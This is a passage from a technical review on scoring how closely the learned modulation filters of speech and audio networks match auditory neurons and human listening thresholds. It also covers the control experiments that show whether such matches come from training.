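The right-hand column gives the entries for the Gabor layer of Riad and colleagues and the awake monkey recordings they compared it with. Where a value depends on the mel formula, the HTK value comes first and the value for nnAudio's default comes second.

| To write down | Gabor layer and monkey cortex |
|---|---|
| Frame step and fastest rate | 10 ms, 50 Hz |
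| Sound covered and slowest full cycle | 1.1 s, 0.9 Hz |
| Number of bands, frequency range and mel formula | 64, 0–8 kHz, probably nnAudio's default |
| Lowest spectral peak possible near 1,000 Hz | 0.66 or 0.9 cycles per octave |
| Finest spectral pattern near 1,000 Hz | 5.3 or 7.2 cycles per octave |
| Compression and normalisation | Logarithm; each recording scaled separately |
| Sign of a falling sweep | Positive by the formula, negative in the text |
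| Rates tested in the animals | 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 Hz |
| Range that both sides cover in time | 8–40 Hz |
| Typical biological values outside the model's range | Median of 0.4 cycles per octave, near 1,000 Hz and above |

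## Scoring the match

Once a model's filters and a set of auditory measurements share axes, a score can express how closely they match as a number. Different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, because each ignores some aspect of the match. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect match and an unrelated model would get.

### Averages and cumulative distributions

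The simplest comparison uses the typical best modulation rate and its spread. When Riad and colleagues compared their filters with monkey cortex, the temporal figure was 16 ± 11 Hz. A layer with half its filters at 5 Hz and half at 27 Hz would have the same mean and standard deviation, even though none of its filters prefers a rate near 16 Hz.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it depends on the whole set of best rates. Suppose five units in a layer prefer 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 Hz, and five neurons prefer 4, 8, 12, 18 and 30 Hz. Then 60% of the units but only 20% of the neurons prefer 6 Hz or lower, a gap of 0.4. The gap is never larger at any other rate, so the statistic is 0.4. Koumura and colleagues defined similarity as one minus this statistic, which is 0.6 here.

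Lists this short can't support a conclusion. If all ten values came from one population, with no ties, a gap of 0.4 or more would appear 87% of the time and a gap of 0.6 or more 36% of the time. With 100 values on each side, a gap of about 0.19 or more would appear by chance only 5% of the time.

The statistic depends only on the order of the values, so it is the same whether they are in Hz or octaves. But it also does not reflect how far apart they are. If the fastest neuron in the example preferred 300 Hz instead of 30, the similarity would still be 0.6.

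The statistic is also computed on only one axis at a time. Suppose a layer has one filter for slow, fine patterns (4 Hz, 2 cycles per octave) and one for fast, coarse ones (16 Hz, 0.25 cycles per octave), while the neurons prefer slow, coarse patterns and fast, fine ones. Both sets have the same temporal values and the same spectral values, so the similarity is 1 on each axis, although no filter matches any neuron.

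### Moving one set of filters onto another

Optimal transport compares both axes together by finding the smallest change that turns one set of filters into the other. Khosla and Williams (2023) explain it with warehouses in *Soft Matching Distance*. Each of $N_a$ warehouses holds $1/N_a$ of the goods, each of $N_b$ others must receive $1/N_b$, and shipping costs more over longer distances. A warehouse can split its shipment, so the two sets can differ in size.

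For example, suppose two filters prefer 4 and 16 Hz, three neurons prefer 4, 8 and 16 Hz, and the cost is the distance in octaves. Each filter sends a third of the total weight to the neuron that prefers the same rate, at no cost, and its remaining sixth to the 8 Hz neuron, one octave away. The total cost is 1/3 of an octave.

When Riad and colleagues compared filters from different tasks this way, they described each filter by four numbers: its temporal modulation, its spectral modulation and its width along each axis. The cost of moving filter $i$ onto filter $j$ is the distance between their four numbers:

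$$M_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{4}\left(\frac{\theta_{ip}-\theta_{jp}}{s_p}\right)^2}$$

Here $\theta_{ip}$ is the value of parameter $p$ for filter $i$, and $s_p$ is the scale that puts the parameters on an equal footing. The distance between the two sets is then

$$d_\lambda=\min_P\left[\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}M_{ij}-\lambda\,h(P)\right],\qquad h(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that filter $i$ sends to filter $j$. Each filter in the first set must send out $1/N_a$ in total, and each filter in the second must receive $1/N_b$. The term $h(P)$ rewards spreading shipments over many partners, which makes the best plan much faster to compute, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Riad and colleagues used $\lambda=0.001$. By this formula, two identical sets of 64 well-separated filters have a distance of about −0.004 instead of 0. A larger $\lambda$ would blur the pairing more.

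The scales $s_p$ are a bigger problem, because they can determine which neuron counts as the closest. For example, the closest neuron to a filter at 4 Hz and 0.5 cycles per octave could be neuron B, which prefers 10 Hz and 0.5 cycles per octave, or neuron C, which prefers 4 Hz and 1 cycle per octave, depending on the scales.

| Scaling | Cost to B | Cost to C | Closer neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.5 | C |
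| Spread of the monkey neurons (11 Hz, 0.55 cycles per octave) | 0.55 | 0.91 | B |
| Bandwidths of human ripple detection (16 Hz, 2 cycles per octave) | 0.38 | 0.25 | C |
| Octaves on both axes | 1.32 | 1.00 | C |

Without scaling, the temporal axis dominates the distance only because its numbers are larger. Scaling by the spread of the data makes the distance depend on which filters are compared, because a few filters at 45 Hz would enlarge the temporal spread and shrink every other temporal difference. Fixed scales from listening experiments avoid this. It is also worth checking whether the conclusion holds under different scales.

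If the second set consists of neurons, another difficulty is that published lists of preferred modulations usually omit the widths. The comparison must then either ignore the widths or fit the same wave patches to the neurons' receptive fields.

### Comparing whole tuning curves

Khosla and Williams apply optimal transport to entire tuning curves, measuring the mismatch between a unit and a neuron as the squared difference between their curves. The comparison includes low-pass units, which have no best rate and so are missing from a histogram of peaks. The method requires tuning curves measured with the same sounds for the model and the animal, which published histograms don't provide.

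The analyst still has to choose the cost function. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) lists squared distance and correlation distance as options. Correlation distance ignores a curve's height, so it suits filters whose height is arbitrary, such as those in the phoneme recogniser of Pešán and colleagues.

These costs compare curves point by point, so they can heavily penalize small shifts in narrow filters. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, measured how far filters moved during training using the Jensen–Shannon distance. It treats each curve as a probability distribution and runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that do not overlap, however far apart they are. Some narrow low-frequency filters had large distances even though their shifts were hard to see in a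 plot. Their filters divide up audio frequency, but the same calculation works for modulation. For bell-shaped modulation curves, a 2 Hz shift gives a distance of 0.40 if the standard deviation of the curves is 2 Hz, but only 0.11 if it is 8 Hz.

Khosla and Williams show that matching each neuron to its most similar unit and averaging the results favours large layers. Suppose two sets of three neurons have nothing in common, and a layer of six units contains a copy of every neuron in both. Each set then scores 1 against the layer, although the sets score 0 against each other. With optimal transport, each set scores 0.5 against the layer, because half the layer's units have no counterpart in that set.

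Many popular measures give the same score when a rotation mixes the units of a layer. One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how alike different sounds are in the model and in the brain. Khosla and Williams point out that such measures therefore ignore the tuning of individual units. That is a drawback for a claim about tuning, unless the network could mix its filters freely without changing its output. Khosla and Williams found that individual tuning was more similar across networks than chance predicts, even in deep layers.

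In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023), Tuckute, Feather and colleagues predicted each brain voxel's response to 165 natural sounds from a weighted mixture of a model's units. A mixture can fit a voxel well even if no unit has the voxel's tuning, so a high prediction score is not evidence that the filters match.

### Threshold curves

A listener's thresholds form a single curve, so the score compares two curves point by point. The next table illustrates this with invented detection thresholds, in decibels, for people and three models. Lower values mean better hearing.

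| | 4 Hz | 16 Hz | 64 Hz | 256 Hz | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −26 | −24 | −20 | −14 | | | |
| Shifted model | −36 | −34 | −30 | −24 | 1 | 10 dB | −10 dB |
| Flat model | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | Undefined | 4.6 dB | 0 dB |
| Stretched model | −31 | −27 | −19 | −7 | 1 | 4.6 dB | 0 dB |

The shifted model detects modulation about three times as shallow as people can, at a depth of 0.016 instead of 0.05 at 4 Hz, yet its thresholds correlate perfectly with theirs. Its root-mean-square error is the largest of the three models, larger even than that of a model equally sensitive to every rate. Correlation also doesn't reveal the fault in the stretched model, whose thresholds change twice as much with rate as people's do.

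Reporting the mean difference also helps separate offset from shape, because the mean squared error is the square of the mean difference plus the variance of the differences. All of the shifted model's error comes from a constant offset, while the flat model's comes entirely from a difference in shape.

Koumura and colleagues trained one network on sounds that kept their overall envelope but had noise in place of their fine detail. Its thresholds correlated with people's about as well as the original network's. In the upper layers, though, its error was larger than the original's, and its thresholds were on average lower than people's. The team suggest that it became more sensitive because the envelope was the only cue left for recognising the sounds.

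They also pooled all six listening experiments into one correlation, which can hide errors in the shape of the tuning curves. Suppose people's thresholds at two rates are −10 and −6 dB with one carrier and −26 and −22 dB with another, while a model's are −6 and −10 dB with the first and −22 and −26 dB with the second. The model has the slope backwards for both carriers, but the pooled correlation is 0.88 because the model gets the difference between carriers right. Calculating the correlation for each carrier separately would reveal the error.

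### What a perfect match would score

Measurements of neurons are noisy, so even a model that reproduced a neuron exactly would not score 1. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, review ways to estimate the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling. If a response has signal variance $\sigma_s^2$ and noise variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and the experimenter averages $n$ repeats, the highest correlation a model can reach is

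$$NC=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

With equal signal and noise, the ceiling is 0.71 for one repeat and 0.89 for four.

The noise variance is unknown, so a common method splits the repeats into two halves and correlates their averages. If that correlation is $r$, the ceiling on a model's correlation is $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$, which is 0.87 for $r=0.6$. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that researchers often leave out the square root. In this example they would get 0.75, which is the ceiling on the share of variance explained. If they used it as the ceiling on correlation, a model with a correlation of 0.75 would seem perfect, although it reaches only 87% of the true ceiling.

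Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators put the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes models look better than they are. One estimator, for instance, counts every difference between repeats as noise, so its estimate is too low if the neuron really does respond differently from one repeat to the next, as the effects of recent sound and arousal suggest.

A noise ceiling measures how well a model could match one particular brain. Feather and colleagues argue that researchers should also report how well one brain matches another, which is usually below that ceiling. Their test compares the distances between every pair of animals with the distances between the model and each animal. The model passes if the two groups of distances do not differ statistically and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

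This test is too easy for a model to pass when a study has few animals. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if all the model's distances are larger, a two-sided rank test can't produce a p-value below 0.1, so it can never reject the model at the usual 0.05 level. The evidence then has to come from the size of the difference. Feather and colleagues note that, as measured by RSA, audio models match people's fMRI data clearly less well than people match each other.

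For listening experiments, the ceiling depends on which score is used. Veugen and colleagues found that their listeners' sensitivity surfaces had very similar shapes but that reaction times were offset by a different amount for each listener. If thresholds behave the same way, two listeners will agree closely by correlation and less well by root-mean-square error. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 dB. A typical listener is then 2 dB from the group average but 2.8 dB from another listener, so the average is easier for a model to match than one person is.

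Repeating the test on the same people shows how much of that disagreement comes from the measurement. Lelo de Larrea-Mancera, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Portable Automated Rapid Testing (PART) for auditory assessment*, tested students with the same equipment twice, with different headphones, and with recorded cafeteria noise in the background. This design separates the effects of equipment and room from ordinary variation between sessions.

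Agreement between laboratories matters most for the neural data. Koumura and colleagues took their distributions for auditory cortex from nine studies but did not report how well those studies agreed. If two laboratories' distributions for the same region had a similarity of only 0.7 to each other, a network layer with a similarity of 0.65 to the region would be about as close a match as the data could show.

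### What an unrelated model would score

The usual floor is the score of the untrained network, which has the same layout but random weights. Koumura and colleagues' untrained networks matched hearing poorly, so most of the trained networks' scores did not come from the layout. Suppose a layer has a similarity of 0.6, its untrained version has 0.5, and measurements from two laboratories agree at 0.75, which sets the ceiling. The layer is then 40% of the way from floor to ceiling (0.1 out of 0.25), which is more informative than the raw similarity of 0.6.

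A simple hand-built model is a tougher comparison. Tuckute and colleagues used a bank of spectrotemporal filters designed to imitate the tuning of auditory cortex. In data from 28 people, most of the 19 trained networks predicted brain responses better than this bank, but some advanced ones did much worse. A trained network that outperforms its untrained version but not the filter bank has learned something useful, yet it describes cortex no better than textbook modulation tuning does.

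### How conventions move the score

Choices that look like technical details can change a score as much as training does. The 2019 study by Koumura and colleagues is a good example because the team documented its choices carefully.

The team ignored any synchrony below 0.01. This threshold affects the upper cutoff rate because nine of the animal studies defined the cutoff as the fastest rate with a significant response. For example, if a unit has a synchrony of 0.32 up to 16 Hz, and it halves with every doubling of the rate above that, the cutoff is 512 Hz with a threshold of 0.01 and 256 Hz with a threshold of 0.02. A cutoff defined at half the maximum synchrony would be 32 Hz in both cases.

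The threshold of 0.01 is also much lower than a typical experiment could use. By the Rayleigh formula, a neuron would need about 30,000 spikes for a vector strength of 0.01 to be significant at p < 0.05. With 1,000 spikes, the smallest significant value is about 0.055. The low threshold could therefore make the network's cutoffs too high, but the team also added a constant to every unit's activity, which lowers the unit's synchrony and partly offsets this.

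The team digitised the neural data from published figures. Where a study had several suitable figures, they chose the clearest or the one with the most neurons. They preferred the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic partly because it does not depend much on the width of a histogram's bars, but wide bars can still affect the score. Suppose 40% of neurons fall in a bar from 8 to 16 Hz, and a layer has exactly the same distribution of best rates, spread evenly within that octave. If the analyst places all those neurons at the centre of the bar, the statistic is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.8. Placing them at the lower edge reduces the similarity to 0.6. Sorting the model's units into the same bars first would give the correct value of 1.

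The treatment of missing tuning affects the score most. An untuned layer scores 0.75 against the auditory nerve because the team counted a lack of tuning to a property as a perfect match if no animal study had reported that property in the nerve. If the team had averaged only over properties with published data, the synchrony cutoff would be the one property left, and the same layer would score 0.

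The rule also makes the score change abruptly. If one unit out of 128 has band-pass rate tuning, the similarities for best rate and upper cutoff both drop from 1 to 0, and the layer's average similarity to the auditory nerve falls by 0.5. Whether that unit counts as tuned can depend on the arbitrary thresholds. The score would change gradually if the rule compared the share of tuned units in the layer and in the region, and then the tuning of those units.

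## Showing that the match comes from training

A speech model's filters can match auditory measurements without having learned anything about hearing. Designers often initialize the filters on a scale derived from hearing, and the filters may barely change during training. The architecture may also allow few other shapes. Speech consists mostly of slow, coarse modulations, so many kinds of model learn similar tuning from it, with or without a task. To test these possibilities, researchers compare the model with versions that start with different filters, are untrained, or are trained on different sounds or for a different task.

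### Filters that stay where they started

Zeghidour and colleagues initialized the filters of their learnable front end, LEAF, on the mel scale, which is based on hearing. If such a filter bank resembles the ear's frequency analysis after training, it already did so before training. Recent work continues this practice. *ISAC* (2025) cites evidence that learnable filter banks benefit from a perceptual starting point, and Maciejko's *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (2026) builds on the LEAF design, including its mel-scale initialization.

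Anderson and colleagues trained LEAF with 40 filters from four starting points: mel spacing, Bark spacing (another scale based on listening experiments), equal spacing in Hz, and random positions sorted by frequency. They used two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species. For comparison, they also trained versions with fixed filters.

| Starting point | Speech: mean distance moved | Speech: AUC, fixed → trained filters | Birds: mean distance moved | Birds: accuracy, fixed → trained filters |
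|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | 0.07 | 0.839 → 0.858 | 0.43 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.816 → 0.846 | 0.30 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.778 → 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.765 → 0.759 | 0.51 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random stretch of speech a higher score than a random stretch without speech. The distance moved is the Jensen–Shannon distance defined in the section on scoring. If a bell-shaped filter shifts slightly and keeps its width, this distance equals the shift divided by the filter's full width at half its maximum, so a distance of 0.13 corresponds to a shift of about an eighth of that width.

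The starting points differ by much more than that. In a bank of 40 filters from 60 to 7,800 Hz, mel spacing by the HTK formula puts 13 filters below 1,000 Hz, while equal spacing puts 4 there. After training for speech detection, each bank still looked much as it did at the start. The only large change was in the bird task, where the random bank moved towards equal spacing.

Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2023), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, also found no visible movement when they trained mel-initialised filters to spot keywords, recognise emotions and identify languages. They suggest that the mel positions may already be optimal. Anderson and colleagues' results count against this. If mel spacing were best for speech, their equally spaced filters should have moved towards it when trained on speech, but these filters moved the least of all and detected speech slightly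 better than the mel filters did.

Equal spacing isn't necessarily the best choice for speech either, because an ordinary mel spectrogram had the highest AUC in the experiment, 0.881. But the filters' final positions clearly depend on their starting ones. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which seems to settle on the nearest acceptable solution.

Another likely reason is that accuracy hardly depends on where the filters are. In the keyword task of Meng and colleagues, accuracy was 94.8% with an untrained front end and 95.2% with a fully trained one. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) compared learnable filters with a fixed mel bank on six tasks and found no consistent advantage. When they raised the front end's learning rate, some of its parameters settled on new values, but classification got worse.

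Meng and colleagues found that training did change one part of LEAF, the per-channel energy normalisation, which can weaken slow modulations. Training could therefore alter a LEAF model's modulation tuning without changing its filters, and someone who inspected only the filters would miss the change.

These studies all concern filters for audio frequency, but modulation filters need the same check. Riad and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training changed theirs. The filters for their two speech detection datasets ended up closer to each other than to the filters for any other task, which would be unlikely if the filters had stayed at their starting values. Plotting the modulations of all 64 filters before and after training would be a more direct test.

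Filters without a fixed formula can change much more during training. For example, the filters of Vieting and colleagues started out random and came to resemble the gammatone filterbank.

### Shapes that the design guarantees

A layer built from Gabor functions can produce only Gabor functions. Zeghidour and colleagues chose Gabor functions because they have the best possible trade-off between precision in time and in frequency, and because each is a clean band-pass filter that is easy to interpret. These properties also make a filter look auditory, and every filter in such a layer has them, whatever the training data.

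Restricting a layer to one filter shape can also prevent a match. Lostanlen, Haider and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of filter layer to copy the output of a gammatone filterbank on recorded vowels (*Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks*). Gammatone filters are asymmetric in time and Gabor filters are symmetric, so a Gabor filter cannot match a gammatone filter exactly.

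Unconstrained filters that started from random numbers reached an error of 2.12. A layer that applied small learned filters to the output of a fixed octave-by-octave analysis reached 2.00. The Gabor layer had an error of 10.14, although it started on the mel scale. Lostanlen and colleagues report that it "barely trains at all", so its error reflects both a poor filter shape and poor training. The Gabor filters were more compact in time and frequency than the gammatone filters they were supposed to copy, so compactness is not evidence of a match with the ear.

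Scoring a bank of Gabor filters with random parameters shows how much of the match comes from the formula itself. The layer of Riad and colleagues allows rates from 0 to 50 Hz. Drawing 64 rates uniformly at random from that range would give a mean of about 25 Hz and a standard deviation of about 14 Hz. Without any training, that mean would be within one standard deviation of the monkey reference, 16 ± 11 Hz.

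Some relationships between temporal and spectral tuning also arise without training. For example, both auditory neurons and the filters of Riad and colleagues show a trade-off between high spectral and high temporal modulation. Młynarski and McDermott (2017) found the same trade-off in their model in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, but they call it an inevitable consequence of the limits on measuring time and frequency together. Reproducing it is therefore only weak evidence that a model's match to auditory neurons comes from training.

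Stacked layers create a different problem, because they can produce tuning to slower modulations without any training. Setting the negative values of amplitude-modulated noise to zero and averaging the result over a sliding window gives an output that follows the envelope. However, a window of $T$ seconds reduces modulations faster than about $0.6/T$ Hz to less than half their original strength. That limit is 60 Hz for a window of 10 milliseconds, 12 Hz for 50 milliseconds and about 3 Hz for 185 milliseconds, the length of sound that the top layer of the 2019 network receives. A stack of such averages would therefore have an upper cutoff that falls from layer to layer, much as it does from the brainstem to the cortex.

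Koumura and colleagues acknowledge that repeated convolution and rectification could bias their networks in this direction. Their untrained network showed no sign of this bias, probably because random weights are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel instead of averaging. But the bias could still appear once training on any task gives the weights some order, so an untrained network is not a sufficient control.

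### Networks that learned something else

Koumura and colleagues therefore trained three control networks with the same layout. For the first, they shuffled the category labels, so that a recording of rain might carry the label "dog". For the second, they kept the labels but shuffled the samples within each recording, which turned every sound into noise that preserved only the original distribution of amplitudes. They trained the third to copy the waveform of natural sounds, which requires no recognition. It had to report the amplitude of the most recent sample, sorted into as many levels as there were sound categories.

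| Network | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sounds, true labels | Match | Match | Match |
| Untrained | Match | No match | No match |
| Shuffled labels | Match | No match; very few tuned units | Match |
| Shuffled waveforms | Match | No match; tuned to rates that are too fast | Match, but with middle brain regions |
| Waveform copying | Match | Partial match with middle brain regions | Partial match with middle brain regions, none with thalamus or cortex |

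The lower layers had no modulation tuning in any version, so their match comes only from the scoring rule for missing tuning.

The result for the upper layers is more surprising, because they still matched the cortex when the labels were shuffled. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise which label goes with each recording, but it still has to output the same label throughout the recording, which probably favours slow tuning. The upper layers' match to the cortex therefore seems to require a classification task, but not meaningful labels.

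The middle layers had the strictest requirements for a match, since they needed training with both natural sounds and the correct labels. Koumura and colleagues say this in their fuller description, but they also list "data naturalness" as the main factor for these layers. That summary is less accurate, because the shuffled-label network was also trained on natural sounds and lost its match. Because they need both, the middle layers are the best evidence that learning to recognise sounds produces auditory-like tuning.

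The scoring method weakens these conclusions a little. A layer's score averages its similarity to all seven brain regions, so a layer can keep a fairly high score while resembling the wrong region. This happened with shuffled waveforms, where the upper layers followed modulations fast enough to resemble the middle of the auditory pathway. A control network should therefore be scored against the region that the original layer matched.

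Koumura and colleagues' second argument that training matters is that more accurate networks tend to be more similar to the auditory system. Over 100 snapshots of one network during training, accuracy and similarity had a rank correlation of 0.84. But almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Across 39 networks with different layouts, the correlation was 0.51 for everyday sounds and 0.33 for speech. These lower correlations are better evidence because the networks are separate cases, and they suggest a real but loose relationship.

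The 2023 listening tests also suggest that the match comes from training. Before training, the networks recognised sounds no better than chance, and their detection thresholds were far from human ones and nearly the same in every layer. Among 20 trained networks of different layouts, those that recognised everyday sounds better had more human-like thresholds in the highest layers. Koumura and colleagues found no such correlation for speech. All the speech networks were at least 50% accurate, whereas some of the networks for everyday sounds had barely learned the task. The correlation for everyday sounds may therefore mostly reflect the difference between networks that learned the task and networks that didn't.

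### Similar tuning without a task

Speech modulations are mostly slow and coarse, so a model trained only to encode speech efficiently might develop tuning similar to the auditory system's. The resemblance would then come from the sounds that both process.

Młynarski and McDermott built such a learner. They passed recordings through 65 filters that imitate the inner ear and trained a model to rebuild the result from 128 short time-frequency patterns, each 203 milliseconds long. The patterns started as random noise, and nobody told the model what any sound was. Training reduced this cost:

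$$E=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t,f}\left(\hat x_{t,f}-x_{t,f}\right)^2+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,t}s_{i,t}$$

Here $x$ is the sound at each time and frequency, $\hat x$ is the model's reconstruction, and $s_{i,t}$ is how strongly the model uses pattern $i$ at time $t$, which is never negative. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, with $\sigma^2$ as the assumed noise. The second term penalises using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The model is therefore trained to find a small set of patterns that can describe any moment of sound with only a few active. A second layer of 100 units then learned which patterns tend to become stronger or weaker together.

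Młynarski and McDermott compared by eye the distributions of modulation tuning in both layers with those of neurons that Miller and colleagues had recorded in the thalamus and cortex of cats. The second layer preferred slower and coarser modulations than the first, as cortical neurons do relative to thalamic ones. Młynarski and McDermott note that some of the slowing may come simply from combining several patterns in one unit.

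The temporal half of this match is also stronger than the spectral half, because the cats' spectral cutoff hardly changed between thalamus and cortex.

Even so, the model reproduced a well-known trend without learning to recognise anything. If a speech recogniser shows only this trend, that is no evidence that its tuning comes from learning to recognise speech. The model also gave similar results when it learned from environmental sounds and animal calls, so the trend is not specific to speech.

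The training sounds did affect the details. Patterns learned from speech had more spectral modulation, including stacks of harmonics like those in a voice, while those learned from environmental sounds had faster temporal modulation. If a speech model matches a brain area better than a model trained on environmental sounds, the reason may be the harmonics in its training data.

The statistics of the training sounds do not fully determine the filters' tuning. Carlin and Elhilali (2013), in *Sustained Firing of Model Central Auditory Neurons Yields a Discriminative Spectro-temporal Representation*, trained 400 filters from random starts on speech, animal calls and outdoor sounds, and rewarded filters whose responses lasted. They compared two ways of keeping the filters from all becoming identical, using the same sounds and reward for both. Requiring the filters' responses to be uncorrelated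 produced filters tuned to the fast and fine edge of the range that natural sounds occupy. Requiring the filters' shapes to be unrelated produced slow filters that covered most of the power in the sounds.

The filters with uncorrelated responses had an average best rate of 23.9 Hz, compared with 9.5 Hz for neurons in ferret cortex. Their average spectral preference was 1.40 cycles per octave, compared with 0.47 for the neurons. But on a measure of distance from the ferret recordings, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.80 and 0.85, despite their very different modulation tuning. A third set, trained to respond rarely but strongly, scored 1.05. A general similarity score can therefore miss the differences in modulation tuning that a comparison is meant to detect.

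Carlin and Elhilali also point out that the slow filters resemble the first few principal components of the sounds, the patterns that account for most of their variation. Standard software can calculate these from a set of spectrograms in minutes. If a recogniser's filters match cortex no better than the principal components of its training data do, the statistics of speech are enough to explain the match.

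### Training on damaged sounds

Another approach keeps the task and removes one property of the sounds. Koumura and colleagues (2023) split each training sound into its envelope and its fine structure, the rapid oscillation under the envelope, and made four altered versions. Two kept the envelope and replaced the fine structure with that of noise, either across the whole signal or separately in 42 frequency bands (33 for speech). The other two kept the fine structure and flattened the envelope in the same two ways. The listening tests stayed the same.

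Networks trained on flattened envelopes never developed human-like thresholds. Networks trained on the envelopes in separate bands matched people as well as the original networks did, but only in the top two layers. Networks trained on the overall envelope had thresholds with the right pattern but were too sensitive, as described in the section on scoring.

These results are informative only if the networks with flattened envelopes learned their task. All four versions recognised everyday sounds well above chance. The network with the overall envelope and the one with the overall fine structure were about equally accurate, yet only the first had a human-like pattern of thresholds, which makes that comparison convincing. For speech, the network that kept only the fine structure in separate bands learned poorly, so its lack of human-like thresholds is much weaker evidence.

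It is not very surprising that a network needs natural envelopes to become sensitive to envelopes. The experiment also shows that recognition training alone is not enough, because networks that learned to recognise sounds by other means did not become human-like. The waveform-copying network received natural sounds but never resembled the cortex. Together, these results suggest that the full match depends on both the sounds and the task.

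### A minimum set of controls

A claim that training produced a model's auditory-like tuning needs at least the following comparisons.

| Control | Alternative it tests | Result that favours training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training, with several sets of random weights | Architecture and starting point | Much lower match than after training |
| A starting point that does not come from hearing, such as equal spacing | Starting point | Similar final tuning and accuracy from both starts |
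| Random parameters in the same formula, or filters without a formula | Filter shape | Random filters match worse; free filters match about as well |
| Shuffled labels, with the same number of training steps | The demands of any classification task | Lower match than with true labels |
| The same sounds without a recognition task | Sound statistics | Lower match than with recognition |
| The same task with flattened envelopes | Training on any sound at all | Lower match, although the network still learns the task |

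Every control should go through the same measurement and scoring as the original model, and each control's accuracy should appear next to its score. Suppose a layer has a similarity of 0.70 to a brain region, its untrained version has 0.45, and a version trained on shuffled labels has 0.60. Training raised the similarity by 0.25, but 0.15 of that did not require true labels. Only the remaining 0.10 can support a claim about learning to recognise speech. If retraining the same model from new random initial weights changes its score by 0.05, even that 0.10 is uncertain.

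The first and third controls need little or no training, so there is no good reason to omit them, even for a model as large as Whisper. Few groups could afford to retrain Whisper with shuffled labels, but they could run the remaining controls on a smaller model with the same kind of layers. The shuffled-label control doesn't apply to wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT pretraining, which uses no transcripts. For these models, a version trained on other sounds, or on speech with flattened envelopes, is a more useful comparison.

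## Interpreting filters outside the biological range

Even a model that passes these controls will probably have some filters that fall outside the auditory measurements. For example, a network that verifies speakers, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, might have a unit whose synchrony tuning curve peaks at 200 Hz, ten times the rate at which sustained synchrony ends in primary auditory cortex. This mismatch could arise because the researcher picked the wrong reference, because the network's layout produced the peak, or because the task requires faster modulations than understanding words does. It is reasonable to conclude that training produced a solution unlike the ear's only if none of these explains the tuning.

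### The wrong reference

A rate of 200 Hz is within the range of some cells in the brainstem's cochlear nucleus. The type of measurement matters too, because comparing the unit with cortical synchrony would have been a mistake if it had peaked at 200 Hz on its rate tuning curve.

This explanation is easy to misuse because the stages of the auditory pathway together cover almost every rate from 1 to 1,000 Hz. A researcher who searches all of them will find a match for nearly any filter. It is better to choose the stage before looking at the tuning, for example from the unit's position in the network. A 200 Hz unit in an early layer fits the auditory pathway quite well if later layers follow progressively slower modulations. The same unit in the last layer would still be a mismatch, even though the cochlear nucleus contains cells with similar tuning.

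### Peaks that come from the layout

The network's layout can also cause unusual tuning. It probably caused the peaks and notches that many units shared in the 2019 networks of Koumura and colleagues. The spacing of a layer's inputs predicts where such features should fall. In layer 12, for example, a unit that weights its three inputs equally has notches at about 25 and 49 Hz, whatever sounds the network learned from. Someone who suspects an artefact can calculate these rates, or train a second network with different spacing and see whether the notches move.

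Downsampling causes a different artefact. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) explains that when a convolution keeps only some of its outputs, frequencies that differ by a multiple of the new sampling rate become indistinguishable. The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 produces 3,200 outputs per second, so a steady tone at 3,300 Hz appears as a 100 Hz fluctuation. If an experimenter modulated that tone at 100 Hz, the unit would appear to follow the modulation even if it only passed the tone. The experimenter could detect the error by playing the tone without modulation, which would still produce the 100 Hz fluctuation, or by moving the tone to 3,350 Hz, which would shift the fluctuation to 150 Hz.

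The order of the filters can also make a model look more like the auditory system than it is. In the newest front end that Vieting and colleagues trained, neighbouring first-layer filters often had neighbouring audio frequencies, a little like the frequency maps in auditory cortex. In two other front ends, the order looked random. The frequency ordering probably arose because the next layer's kernels combine only three neighbouring channels at a time, so it helps if related frequencies are adjacent.

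### When the task needs other modulations

The tuning of Riad and colleagues' Gabor layer depended on the task it was trained for. When they trained it to verify speakers, only 19% of its filters, about 12 of 64, stayed in the region of low temporal and spectral modulation, and the filters moved away from low spectral modulations in particular. The share that stayed in this region was at most 35% for detecting speech and 70% for classifying zebra finch calls by type.

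This agrees with a listening experiment in which Elliott and Theunissen asked the people who transcribed their filtered sentences whether each speaker was a man or a woman. When they removed spectral modulations from 3 to 7 cycles per kilohertz, the band that contains the harmonics of most female voices, listeners were right only 79% of the time. Of the speakers they misjudged, 95% were women. If half the sentences came from women, listeners mistook about 40% of the women's sentences for men's and only 2% of the men's for women's. Removing the finer modulations typical of male voices had no significant effect, so listeners seem to assume that a speaker is male unless they hear evidence of a higher voice.

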